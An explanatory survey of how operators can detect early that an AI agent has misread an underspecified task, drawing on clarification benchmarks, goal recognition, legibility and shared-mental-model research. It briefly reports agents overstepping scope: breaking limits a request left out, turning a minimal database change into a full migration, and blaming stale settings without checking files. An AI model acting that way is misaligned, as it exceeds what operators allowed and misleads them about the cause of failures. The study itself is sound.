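# Detecting early that a person and an AI agent understand a task differently

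## What it means for a person and an agent to understand a task differently

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like edit files, run commands or book flights. A person describes a task in ordinary words, which leave some details out, and the agent works through it step by step, often with nobody watching each step. If the agent fills in a missing detail differently from what the person meant, it can do competent work for a long time on something nobody wanted, with more to undo the longer it continues.

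*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example from the public logs of 20,574 coding sessions. A developer with a web page of trending memes asked the agent whether they could paginate it. The agent agreed, said it would make the page "scrollable", and built infinite scroll, which loads new items as the visitor moves down instead of dividing them into pages. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that there was no need to because the scrolling already took care of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the developer probably had explicit page controls in mind. The developer never says so outright in the excerpt, so the evidence is the question about how to get to the next page.

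The developer here is the *operator*, the person who gives the agent its task and knows what was meant. The agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of its steps on the task. A *reading* is one way of understanding the task: what to produce, from what, on what target and within what limits. The *intended reading* is the operator's, in this case page-by-page navigation. The *committed reading* is the one the agent acts on, in this case infinite scroll, whether or not the agent states it. An observer can work out the committed reading from the code the agent wrote, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model. A *mismatch* is a difference between the intended and committed readings that changes the result. If the developer would have been happy with either kind of page, the same code would not have involved a mismatch.

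### When an instruction has more than one reading

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, gives a definition that also applies to other work. It uses *o* for what the agent has in front of it, the prompt and the data, and C(*o*) for the set of readings that *o* admits. The intended reading is θ\*, and the reading the agent commits to is θ̂. If C(*o*) has a single member, the agent should act on it. If it has more than one, an agent that commits without asking may choose a θ̂ that differs from θ\*. Stoisser and colleagues expect the agent to notice that something is missing and ask, since nothing in *o* singles out θ\*.

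Because *o* includes the data, the agent can rule out some readings by looking at it. For the meme page, C(*o*) included at least numbered pages, next and previous buttons, and infinite scroll. If every other page on the site had used numbered links, the agent could have narrowed the set to one by reading the code, and the developer's brief request would have been enough. An *underspecified instruction* is therefore one that still fits more than one reading after the agent has looked at the files or data.

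Strictly speaking, every instruction has more than one reading, since the agent always has some freedom over names, layout and order of work. Stoisser and colleagues deal with this by using a checklist. It requires at least two reasonable alternatives that the data doesn't rule out, and settling between them must change a choice that a competent solver should make. People and language models applied the checklist to each task, so membership of C(*o*) is a matter of judgment and can't be computed.

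Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, sort the gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context (inputs, sources, environment) or the constraints on what the agent may do. Any of these can be ambiguous or missing. For example, one task asks for a line count of a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file but doesn't say what to produce. They ran 48 tasks, each in seven versions, on five models (two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3) under four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs. With the goal missing, they completed 13.8%, partly because some stopped to ask and nobody answered. With the constraints missing, they completed 77.5%, but none succeeded because every completed run broke a limit that the request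 had left out.

That zero is partly due to the design, since the researchers included tools in the tasks that reach off-limits material. The result still points to a problem for operators, because a gap in the limits leaves the work looking finished, while a gap in the goal tends to stop it.

Stoisser and colleagues score agents by the rule that an agent should ask whenever a request has more than one possible interpretation. That rule is too strict for daily work, and the companies that build agents do not adopt it. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI wants them to avoid trivial questions, make a safe guess where one exists, state their assumptions, and limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want requests interpreted "neither too literally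 nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. They reserve clarifying questions for genuine ambiguity.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess about the task is wrong, *R* the time needed to redo the work, and *q* the time the operator needs to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *R* is greater than *q*. With a one-in-five chance of a wrong guess and half an hour of rework, the expected loss is six minutes, so the agent should ask a question that takes a minute to answer. If the rework takes only two minutes, the expected loss is 24 seconds and the agent should guess. This rule fails when the agent hasn't noticed that the task can be read another way, because it then in effect sets *p* to zero and won't ask, whatever the values of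 *R* and *q*.

### Failures that resemble a mismatch

An operator often cannot tell from a wrong result alone what caused it. The cause may be a mismatch, or the agent may have broken a rule it had, failed at a task it had read correctly, or misjudged the state of the files or the machine. These problems call for different remedies, and a clarifying question helps with hardly any of them.

Tang and colleagues describe agents that were asked for a minimal database change, allowing empty values in one column, and expanded it into a full migration workflow. The instruction already stated the limit, so asking the operator about it would have added nothing. It helps more to keep the rule in the model's context throughout the work, as Huang and colleagues advise builders of harnesses, or to withhold the tool the agent would need to break it. An agent that opens a forbidden file after reading the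 prohibition has broken a rule. If the operator had the prohibition in mind but left it out, the agent has acted on a reading of the task with wider limits than the operator intended, which is a mismatch.

An agent can also understand a task correctly and still fail to carry it out. Another developer in the logs asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote one that expected a date function to return 1961 when the function in fact returned 1936. The agent understood that the developer wanted working tests. Running the test exposed the error at once, which discussing the developer's intent would not have done. OpenAI's Model Spec makes the same distinction. Its example of misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To prevent this, it tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask. For execution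 errors, it tells the model to take care with facts and reasoning, express uncertainty openly, and control side effects.

In a third session, the disagreement was about the project itself. The developer pasted build errors that named particular source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed stale settings at the hosting service. The developer rebuilt and got the same errors from the same files. The developer was the wrong person to ask, because checking the files being built would have settled the question. Published counts do not always separate this kind of disagreement from a mismatch in how the task is understood. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, has a "false premise" category that covers unverified assumptions about both the task and the environment.

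One way to classify a case is to ask what information would have made the agent act differently. If the agent needed a statement of what the operator wanted, and the instruction didn't include it, the case is a mismatch in understanding. If the instruction already included that statement, the agent broke a rule. If the output of a command would have changed what the agent did, the agent misjudged the situation. If no information would have changed it, the task was beyond the agent's ability.

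A real case can fit more than one category, though. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and switched the document to 4:3, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Tang and colleagues label this both a misread intention and an overreach. When two of the researchers independently labeled 100 episodes, their labels matched exactly on the form of the failure in 79% of episodes and on its cause in 65%.

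### What "early" can mean

In the strictest sense, an early sign comes before the agent has taken any action. The operator can then correct the misunderstanding in one sentence. But the agent also knows least at that point, so it might ask questions it could have answered by reading the files. Stoisser and colleagues allow for this in their experiments by letting the agent explore the data, but not start modeling, before it writes its one question.

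"Early" can also mean before the first action that is hard to undo, a looser sense that is often more useful. Deleting, buying and sending are hard to undo, while reading files and drafting text are not. An agent can also delay a hard-to-undo action or replace it with a reversible one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an inbox cleared of unread newsletters and old promotions. The recommended response is to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, which gives the user time to object. Askell and Carlsmith similarly compare the agent to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

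In the last sense, "early" means before *lock-in*. In failed trajectories, Zhao and colleagues marked the *decisive error*, which in hindsight determined the failure, and the lock-in, the step after which they observed no recovery. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error came by step 7. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through a trajectory, based on 60 trajectories. Both figures cover all kinds of failure, not just mismatches in understanding.

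Lock-in also describes how agents behaved without intervention. Zhao and colleagues report seeing no recovery but do not claim that it was impossible, and an operator who notices a locked-in agent can still stop it and discard its work so far. The meme page is a mild case by this standard because the agent did nothing that was hard to undo. A correction would still have required little rework when the developer asked their question, although the agent kept its interpretation even then.

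### Where a reading shows, and how far to trust a sign

Before the agent delivers a result, its questions, stated plans and actions can show how it understands the task. If the agent had asked whether to use numbered pages or continuous scrolling, the developer would have seen both readings. Some questions are too vague to show this. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify ambiguous requests, counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it names no missing detail. An operator who gets that question learns that something is unclear, but not what the agent would do next.

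OpenAI's example of a stated plan is a business trip to London. The user gives the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel. Before booking, the assistant lists what it is about to do, including two things the user never mentioned, a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000. The user can then strike out either one. In the meme session, the plan contained a sign of the misunderstanding, the word "scrollable", but the agent stated the plan and built the page in the same turn, so the developer had no chance to object first. *ClarEval* also counts it as a failure when an agent announces that it will assume the data is sorted, because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking. That is a fair criticism of the agent, but a stated assumption is still far better than a silent one for an operator who is reading along.

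When an agent neither asks questions nor explains itself, a person can only judge how it understood the task from its actions. *ClarEval* gives the example of a request to "clean up" data, which the agent takes to mean `dropna`, a command that by default deletes every row with a missing value. Anyone who sees the command can tell how the agent interpreted the request, provided they know that other kinds of cleaning would have kept the rows. They could not have told from seeing the agent open the data file, because it would do that first under any interpretation.

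All of these signs can mislead, and two numbers measure how reliable they are. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer looks at the first steps of 100 tasks, and in 20 of them the agent is working from a reading the operator did not intend. If the reviewer raises 15 alarms and 12 are right, precision is 12 out of 15, or 80%, and recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise if the other is ignored. Objecting to every task would give 100% recall but only 20% precision, while making a single correct objection would give 100% precision but only 5% recall.

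Precision also depends on how common mismatches are. Suppose the same reviewer works for an operator whose instructions are so clear that the 20 mismatches are spread over 500 tasks. The reviewer still catches 12 and still raises false alarms on 3 in 80 sound tasks, which makes 18 false alarms over the 480 sound tasks. Precision drops to 12 out of 30, or 40%, although the reviewer has not become any worse. A benchmark where half the tasks are ambiguous will therefore overstate the precision of a sign that has to work where few tasks are ambiguous.

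The agent's questions can be scored in the same way, with underspecified instructions as the real cases. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask questions, reports that its agent asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3 (its recall). The agent chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all instructions, both vague and clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on this second measure, so some of them asked more often when nothing was missing.

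Agents without such training can ask much less often. In Huang and colleagues' runs with underspecified instructions, agents asked questions in 26.6% of cases under one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. An operator who took the lack of a question to mean that the instruction was clear would have been wrong in most of these runs.

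## How an action can show which task an agent is pursuing

AI researchers use the term *goal recognition* for working out an agent's goal from its actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. The observer knows the possible actions, the starting situation, and a finite list of goals the agent might have. The observer then sees some of the agent's actions, in order, and has to pick the goal that best explains them.

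*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives the example of an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. When the agent puts E on D, RED and BED remain plausible, but SAD becomes unlikely because the agent would have to take E off again. If the agent then puts R on E, this shows that the word is RED.

When an agent gets an underspecified instruction, the candidate goals are the possible interpretations of that instruction, and the actions are steps like opening a file, editing it or running a command. Goal recognition estimates which interpretation the agent is acting on, not the one the person intended.

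### Updating a belief after each action

The observer starts with a probability for each reading and revises it after each action using Bayes' rule. If *h* is what the agent has done so far and *a* is its next action, the new probability of a reading θ is

P(θ | *h*, *a*) = P(*a* | θ, *h*) × P(θ | *h*) / Σ P(*a* | θ′, *h*) × P(θ′ | *h*)

where the sum runs over every reading θ′ on the list. P(*a* | θ, *h*) is the chance that an agent working from θ would take action *a* at that point. With only two readings, odds are simpler:

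new odds = old odds × P(*a* | θ₁, *h*) / P(*a* | θ₂, *h*)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio* of the action. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. A *revealing action* has a ratio far above or below 1.

Suppose an observer is watching the agent that the developer asked to paginate the meme page, and assumes it is building either infinite scroll or numbered pages. "Paginate" usually means numbered pages, so the observer initially gives infinite scroll a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. All numbers here are illustrative.

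| Action | Chance under infinite scroll | Chance under numbered pages | Likelihood ratio | Belief in infinite scroll afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the list component | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Changes the data request to fetch 20 memes at a time | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Adds a scroll listener (code that runs when the visitor scrolls) | 60% | 2% | 30 | 92% |

The observer learns nothing from seeing the agent open the component. The scroll listener multiplies the odds by 30, from 0.375 to 11.25. The result also depends on the starting belief. An observer who had given infinite scroll only a 1% chance would put it at 31% after the same three actions, and might let the agent carry on.

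The observer also has to look at what the agent put into each edit, because a log might record both the second and third actions as "edit file". Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. Repeated runs mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The average was lower, at 0.69, for the arguments, which are the details the agent passes to a tool. For deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument similarity fell to 0.52. Most of these differences were harmless, like a date in another format, and agreement on arguments did not predict whether the agent succeeded. An observer needs specific readings of the task to compare in order to know which differences matter.

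Runs that differ tend to do so early. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of first differences came in the first two steps. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports large differences between models. Runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model, but on only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at that step was also a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be right, scoring 0.49 to 0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the first steps of two runs is therefore a weak test for a mismatch, and a model that always starts the same way may be misreading the task the same way every time.

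Nobody has a table of likelihoods for real coding tasks, but a language model can estimate them. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model generates hypotheses about what an agent prefers, then estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a robot's human partner. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal and compares that with what the person did.

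Language models vary a lot in how well they use such evidence. Gusmão and colleagues tested four of them on planning problems such as block stacking and deliveries, with about 14 candidate goals per problem. As the share of actions shown rose from 10% to 100%, accuracy rose from 44% to 45% for GPT-4o, from 47% to 79% for GPT-5.4, and from 67% to 97% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. A conventional program went from 45% to 99% by counting *landmarks*, steps that every plan for reaching a goal must include. These figures overstate the models' accuracy when few actions are shown, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among several tied for first place. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B named almost five goals on average. Those actions also came from anywhere in the plan, so the test does not measure what a model can infer from the first tenth of a run.

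### How many steps can pass before the goal shows

Some tasks let an agent do a lot of work before any action separates the candidate goals. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure this with *worst-case distinctiveness*, or wcd, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal route before its goal becomes clear. If Π\*(G) is the set of optimal routes to goal G, then

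wcd = max { length of π : π begins a route in Π\*(G′) and a route in Π\*(G″), G′ ≠ G″ }

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) illustrates this with a small grid. The agent starts at S and moves toward either A or B, going one cell up, down, left or right at each step.

```
A . . . B
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Every shortest route has six steps, four up and two to the side. An agent heading for either A or B can take all four upward steps first, in which case an observer can't tell which goal it is pursuing until the fifth step. The wcd is therefore 4. Most routes reveal the goal sooner. An agent choosing at random among the 15 shortest routes to A would take an average of 1.3 steps up before its first step left.

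If the move from S to the cell above it is blocked, the agent has to start by going left or right, so its first move reveals the goal and the wcd falls to 0. Both goals are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues call this kind of change *goal recognition design*, and they only allow changes that make no goal harder to reach. Their example is an airport that puts up a barrier so that passengers for domestic and international flights separate earlier. Across four sets of test problems, their faster search method found an improvement that met this condition in 9% to 47% of cases.

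An operator can do something similar by choosing where the agent begins. On the meme page, fetching memes in batches is useful under both readings, so an agent that starts there can write a lot of code before showing which reading it has. If the operator tells it to start with whatever the visitor will use to reach the next memes, the first edit will show this. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for agents that call tools. The system ranks the possible goals, asks the user to clarify when the request is ambiguous, and withholds later tools until it has enough support for one goal. This is meant to prevent "wrong-goal execution", in which a valid sequence of tool calls serves a goal the user did not intend.

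The wcd counts every step equally, whether the agent reads a file or deletes a folder. A more useful measure for an operator is how much work there will be to undo by the time the agent's actions show how it has understood the task.

### Legible and predictable motion

Even if the task stays the same, an agent can choose a route that shows its goal sooner. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion *predictable* if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If a robot arm is reaching for one of two objects that stand side by side, moving straight toward its target is predictable. Swinging out to the side away from the other object takes longer but is more legible, because it shows earlier which object the arm is reaching for.

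Both formulas use C(ξ), the cost of a path ξ, which could simply be its length. They assume that people expect efficient movement.

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

G\* is the robot's actual goal, and P(G\* | ξ up to *t*) is the probability the observer assigns to that goal after watching the path ξ until time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) shrinks over time, so legibility is an average of this probability that counts early moments most.

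On the grid without the barrier, an agent heading for A takes six steps, weighted 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it goes up first, the observer's belief in A is 50% for four steps and 100% for the last two, which gives a legibility of 0.57. If it goes left first, the belief is 100% throughout and legibility is 1. Both routes have six steps, so they are equally predictable, and unlike the robot arm, the agent can be more legible without taking a longer path.

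The experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict and supported their models of how people make these inferences. A follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), tested how far a robot could exaggerate its movements. Exaggeration up to a limit made the robot's goal significantly clearer to novice users. Beyond that limit, the motion confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

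The same conflict arises in coding. It is sensible for an agent to read the code, prepare the data and build the visible part last, and this order would seem normal to a developer who knows the goal. But a developer who is trying to find out how the agent understood the request would rather see a rough version of the page controls first.

### Where the assumptions fail for language-model agents

On the grid, a step left rules out B because Keren and colleagues assume that agents act optimally, and an agent heading for B would never waste a step. If an agent heading for B instead stepped left one time in 20, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.33 / 0.05, or 6.7, because a third of the shortest routes to A begin with a step left. Starting from even odds, the observer's belief in A would then rise to 87% instead of 100%.

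Language-model agents do stray from their tasks, and not at random. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids to a marked square. It made more wasteful moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. In one version, the researchers left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were toward the key. An observer who considered "fetch the key" a possible goal would have counted those moves as evidence for it.

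Random slips tend to cancel out over a longer run, but a habit like this one keeps shifting the belief in the same direction. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended wcd to agents that do not act optimally. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, object that such work only limits how far an agent may deviate, whereas people deviate systematically. Their method starts from a model of how the agent actually behaves, such as a neural network trained on human decisions. In tests with people, it produced environments where goals were easier to recognize. An observer of coding agents also needs to know their habits, because if an agent adds tests to everything it writes, a new test file is no evidence of how it understood the request.

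A more serious problem is that the list of candidates may leave out the agent's actual reading. Pereira and colleagues define goal recognition so that the true goal is always on the list, but an operator can't write down every way an agent might take a request. Suppose the agent on the meme page is building a "Load more" button, which the observer hasn't thought of. Adding that button is unlikely under both listed readings, say 3% under infinite scroll and 1% under numbered pages. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the observer's belief in infinite scroll rises from 20% to 43%. A second action with the same ratio would raise it to 69%. The observer becomes surer of a reading the agent does not have because the probabilities on the list have to add up to 100%.

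Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about does not include distance from the table. Ordinary updating only compares the hypotheses on the list, so Bobu and colleagues also have the robot estimate how well any of them fits. They model the chance of a person's input *u* under hypothesis θ as

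P(*u* | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(*u*))

where C_θ(*u*) is the cost of the input if θ is what the person wants. With β at 0 the person is acting at random, and with a very large β they are acting almost perfectly. If the robot's estimate of β is low under every hypothesis, the right one is probably missing. The observer of the meme page can apply the same check by noticing that 3% and 1% are both low, and asking the agent what it is building before settling on the better of two poor explanations.

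This check is less dependable for coding agents than for a robot arm. Any exact piece of code is improbable under every interpretation of the task, so whether an action looks surprising depends on how broadly the observer describes it. "Adds a button" is much more likely than "adds a gray button labeled Load more". An action can also fit poorly because the agent understands the task correctly but is carrying it out badly. Bobu and colleagues tested only arm movements with a few possible objectives, and they warn that a richer set of hypotheses can fit almost any single input if slight noise is allowed. Ruling out every hypothesis may take many inputs.

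Knowing which interpretation the agent has acted on helps only an observer who also knows which one the person intended. An automated monitor that sees the same ambiguous request may interpret it as the agent did and not flag a scroll listener as a mistake, so it needs the task's requirements as well as the agent's steps. The operator is better placed to notice a mismatch but may not have settled on an interpretation. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent produces, so an edit that matched what the developer wanted when the agent made it can be a mismatch a few turns later.

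## Shared mental models in human teams

An observer who has worked out how the agent understands the task still has to compare that with what the operator meant. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have similarly compared the *mental models* of people on a team, meaning the organized knowledge they use to explain how something works and predict what it will do next. Team members have a *shared mental model* when they understand the task and the team similarly enough to coordinate.

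The idea of shared mental models came from watching expert teams, which often coordinate without saying much. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out the theory in 1993. On this theory, if members expect the same things to happen next, each can prepare for what the others are about to do without asking. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), list the four areas of knowledge in the original theory: the equipment, the task, the way members interact, and the members themselves. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance* (2000), reduced these to a model of the task and a model of the team.

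On the meme page, the developer and the agent differed about the task. A person can also be wrong about the agent as a teammate. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, gives the example of a user who thinks a coding agent can't read the files that `.gitignore` excludes from version control. That user may send sensitive data to an outside company without knowing it. Pilots can be wrong about their autopilot in a similar way. Asking the user what they want built would not reveal this kind of error.

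### From ratings to a similarity score

One common way to measure similarity starts with a list of concepts from the task. Each person, working alone, rates how closely related every pair of concepts is. A program then turns each set of ratings into a network and compares the networks.

Suppose a pilot and a gunner share a simulated fighter plane and rate how closely five concepts are related: climbing, airspeed, fuel, enemy position and firing. Each person rates all ten pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). In this invented example, both give 7 to climbing and airspeed, 6 to enemy position and firing, and 5 to climbing and enemy position. They also agree on five weak pairs, rated 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. They differ only on two pairs involving fuel. The pilot gives 6 to airspeed and fuel and 4 to climbing and fuel, while the gunner gives 4 to airspeed and fuel and 6 to climbing and fuel.

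Pathfinder, a widely used program, keeps a direct link between two concepts unless a chain through other concepts is stronger. A chain's strength is the strength of its weakest link. The pilot's rating for climbing and fuel is 4, but the chain through airspeed has links of 7 and 6, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. Each network ends up with four links. To compare the two networks, Pathfinder takes each concept and divides the number of neighbors it has in both networks by the number it has in either.

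| Concept | Neighbors for the pilot | Neighbors for the gunner | In common / in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | airspeed, enemy position | airspeed, enemy position, fuel | 2/3 |
| Airspeed | climbing, fuel | climbing | 1/2 |
| Fuel | airspeed | climbing | 0/2 |
| Enemy position | climbing, firing | climbing, firing | 2/2 |
| Firing | enemy position | enemy position | 1/1 |

The average of the last column is 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method correlates the two lists of ratings directly and gives 0.90 here. A similarity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

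Two people can have a high score and both be wrong. Suppose the gunner had given the same ratings as the pilot, for a similarity of 1. An experienced instructor might link airspeed to each of the other four concepts and link none of those four to each other. The pilot's and gunner's networks would then each score only 0.4 when compared with the instructor's. Researchers call the match between members *similarity* and the match with an expert *accuracy*.

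The operator is the expert on what the operator meant, so an agent's understanding of the task is accurate to the extent that it matches the operator's. Even complete agreement between two agents that check each other's work doesn't ensure accuracy, because both can settle on a reading that the operator never had in mind.

### How much a shared model helps

Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator on a PC. Each student rated pairs of concepts individually, and the researchers measured how similar teammates' mental models were, separately for the task and the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Similarity was linked to performance only through *team process*, which is how members work together, such as by planning, coordinating and backing each other up. If that holds generally,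 a difference in understanding should show in how a team works before it shows in the result.

The effects were small, however. In a second review, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list one network-analysis study with 56 teams, almost certainly this one, and give its correlations as 0.17 with team process and 0.14 with performance.

Their larger review, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combines 65 studies of 3,738 teams and about 18,240 people. It also covers research on *transactive memory*, which is team members' knowledge of who knows what. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

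| What the studies measured | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of members' models | 0.33 (11 studies) | 0.30 (28 studies) |
| Accuracy of members' models | 0.32 (10 studies) | 0.34 (15 studies) |
| Knowing who knows what | 0.62 (10 studies) | 0.44 (26 studies) |

If similarity and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.30 means that a team with above-average similarity has about a 60% chance of above-average performance. That supports the theory but is of little use for predicting whether a particular team will fail. The correlation also varied a lot, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that it lies between 0.05 and 0.54 in 80% of settings. For similarity and accuracy taken together, the correlation with performance was 0.42 when people rated the team's performance and 0.26 when researchers used an objective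 result such as a simulation score.

The last row of the table suggests that an operator and an agent don't need to know all the same things. It may matter more that the agent recognizes which facts only the operator has.

The choice of measure also affects what researchers find. In their measurement review of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared mental models had a correlation of 0.27 with team process when members had rated pairs of concepts, but −0.05 when they had filled in ordinary questionnaires. They warn against fine comparisons because some of these figures come from only a handful of studies. Still, a team whose members give the same answers on a questionnaire may not work well together.

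### Signs that appear during the work

Rating 20 concepts in pairs takes 190 ratings, which nobody can stop to do in the middle of an emergency. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that such methods are least practical in disaster response, military and medical settings, where shared models are thought to matter most. A sign that is useful during the work therefore has to come from what the team already does.

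The *anticipation ratio* is one possible measure of how well a crew's members share an understanding of their task. It is the number of messages that give information divided by the number that ask for it, so 12 messages that give information and 4 that ask for it make a ratio of 3. A high ratio suggests that members know what the others need before anyone asks. If the ratio falls during a mission, their understanding may have started to diverge.

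Support for this interpretation is mostly indirect. In *Team Mental Models and Team Performance* (2006), Lim and Klein cite theorists' idea that members with similar models can anticipate each other when they have little time to talk. The flight-simulator result fits that idea, but team process covers much more than who volunteers information. A crew may also ask more questions because the mission has become harder.

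With an AI agent, the ratio could easily be misleading. Agents write long reports and, as Huang and colleagues found, seldom ask questions, so their ratio would be high whether or not they had understood the task. An operator can learn more from what the agent volunteers than from the ratio. If the agent reports that new memes load as the visitor scrolls, a developer who expected page numbers can see the mismatch at once.

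### Common ground between a person and a model

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a person and a language model can't see the same things. *Common ground* is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know that they share. In the test, a helper sees a target pattern of four puzzle pieces and describes it by text chat to a worker, who can't see it and picks from 24 similar pieces. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. In half of the sessions, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

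People with GPT-4.1 as their helper completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the model could see their work. With or without this shared view, the pairs did not improve from one puzzle to the next. In earlier research with human pairs, people who lost the shared view made up for it by talking more, describing things more fully and asking for clarification more often. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words either way, and they clarified and corrected less without the view. Many messages were just "done" or "ok". In one session, a worker asked whether a piece was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece.

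The condition with more mistakes therefore typically had few questions and quick agreement, so an operator who took a smooth conversation as a sign of understanding would have been most confident there. Seeing the unfinished work was more useful. Poelitz and colleagues stress that their results apply to their particular interface and to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

### Measuring and repairing mismatch with robots

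Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, measured the gap between what people mean to teach a robot and what it learns. They had 150 people teach a simulated robot the rules of a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens of different colors, shapes and sizes. In each of up to 25 rounds, the participant showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach in at most ten words. The robot learned only from the tokens. GPT-4 Turbo matched the typed intention to a list of concepts the robot could learn, and the researchers calculated

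mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the person intended) / (all learned concepts)

A score of 0 is a full match. A score of 1 means that the robot learned nothing, or nothing the person intended.

In one example from Richter and colleagues, a participant wants to teach "different shapes and colors" but shows two circles and a square, each in a different color. The robot learns the color rule but not the shape rule. They give this a score of 0.5, but their formula, which measures precision, gives 0 because the participant did intend the one concept that the robot learned. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would measure recall and give 0.5.

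One group of 50 participants got feedback based on the mismatch score, a second was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third got no feedback. The groups reached 81%, 73% and 68% of the maximum score, respectively. The first group's lead over the second only just passed a one-sided significance test, and its members were no more confident that they understood how the robot learned. Like goal recognition, the method depends on a complete list, in this case of what the robot can learn.

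*Model reconciliation* tries to remove the differences as well as find them. In the original approach, a robot compares its own model with what it takes the person's model to be, then explains where they differ. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side starts with a correct model. They want to minimize

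*d*(what the person expects the robot to do, what the robot does) + *d*(what the robot expects the person to do, what the person does)

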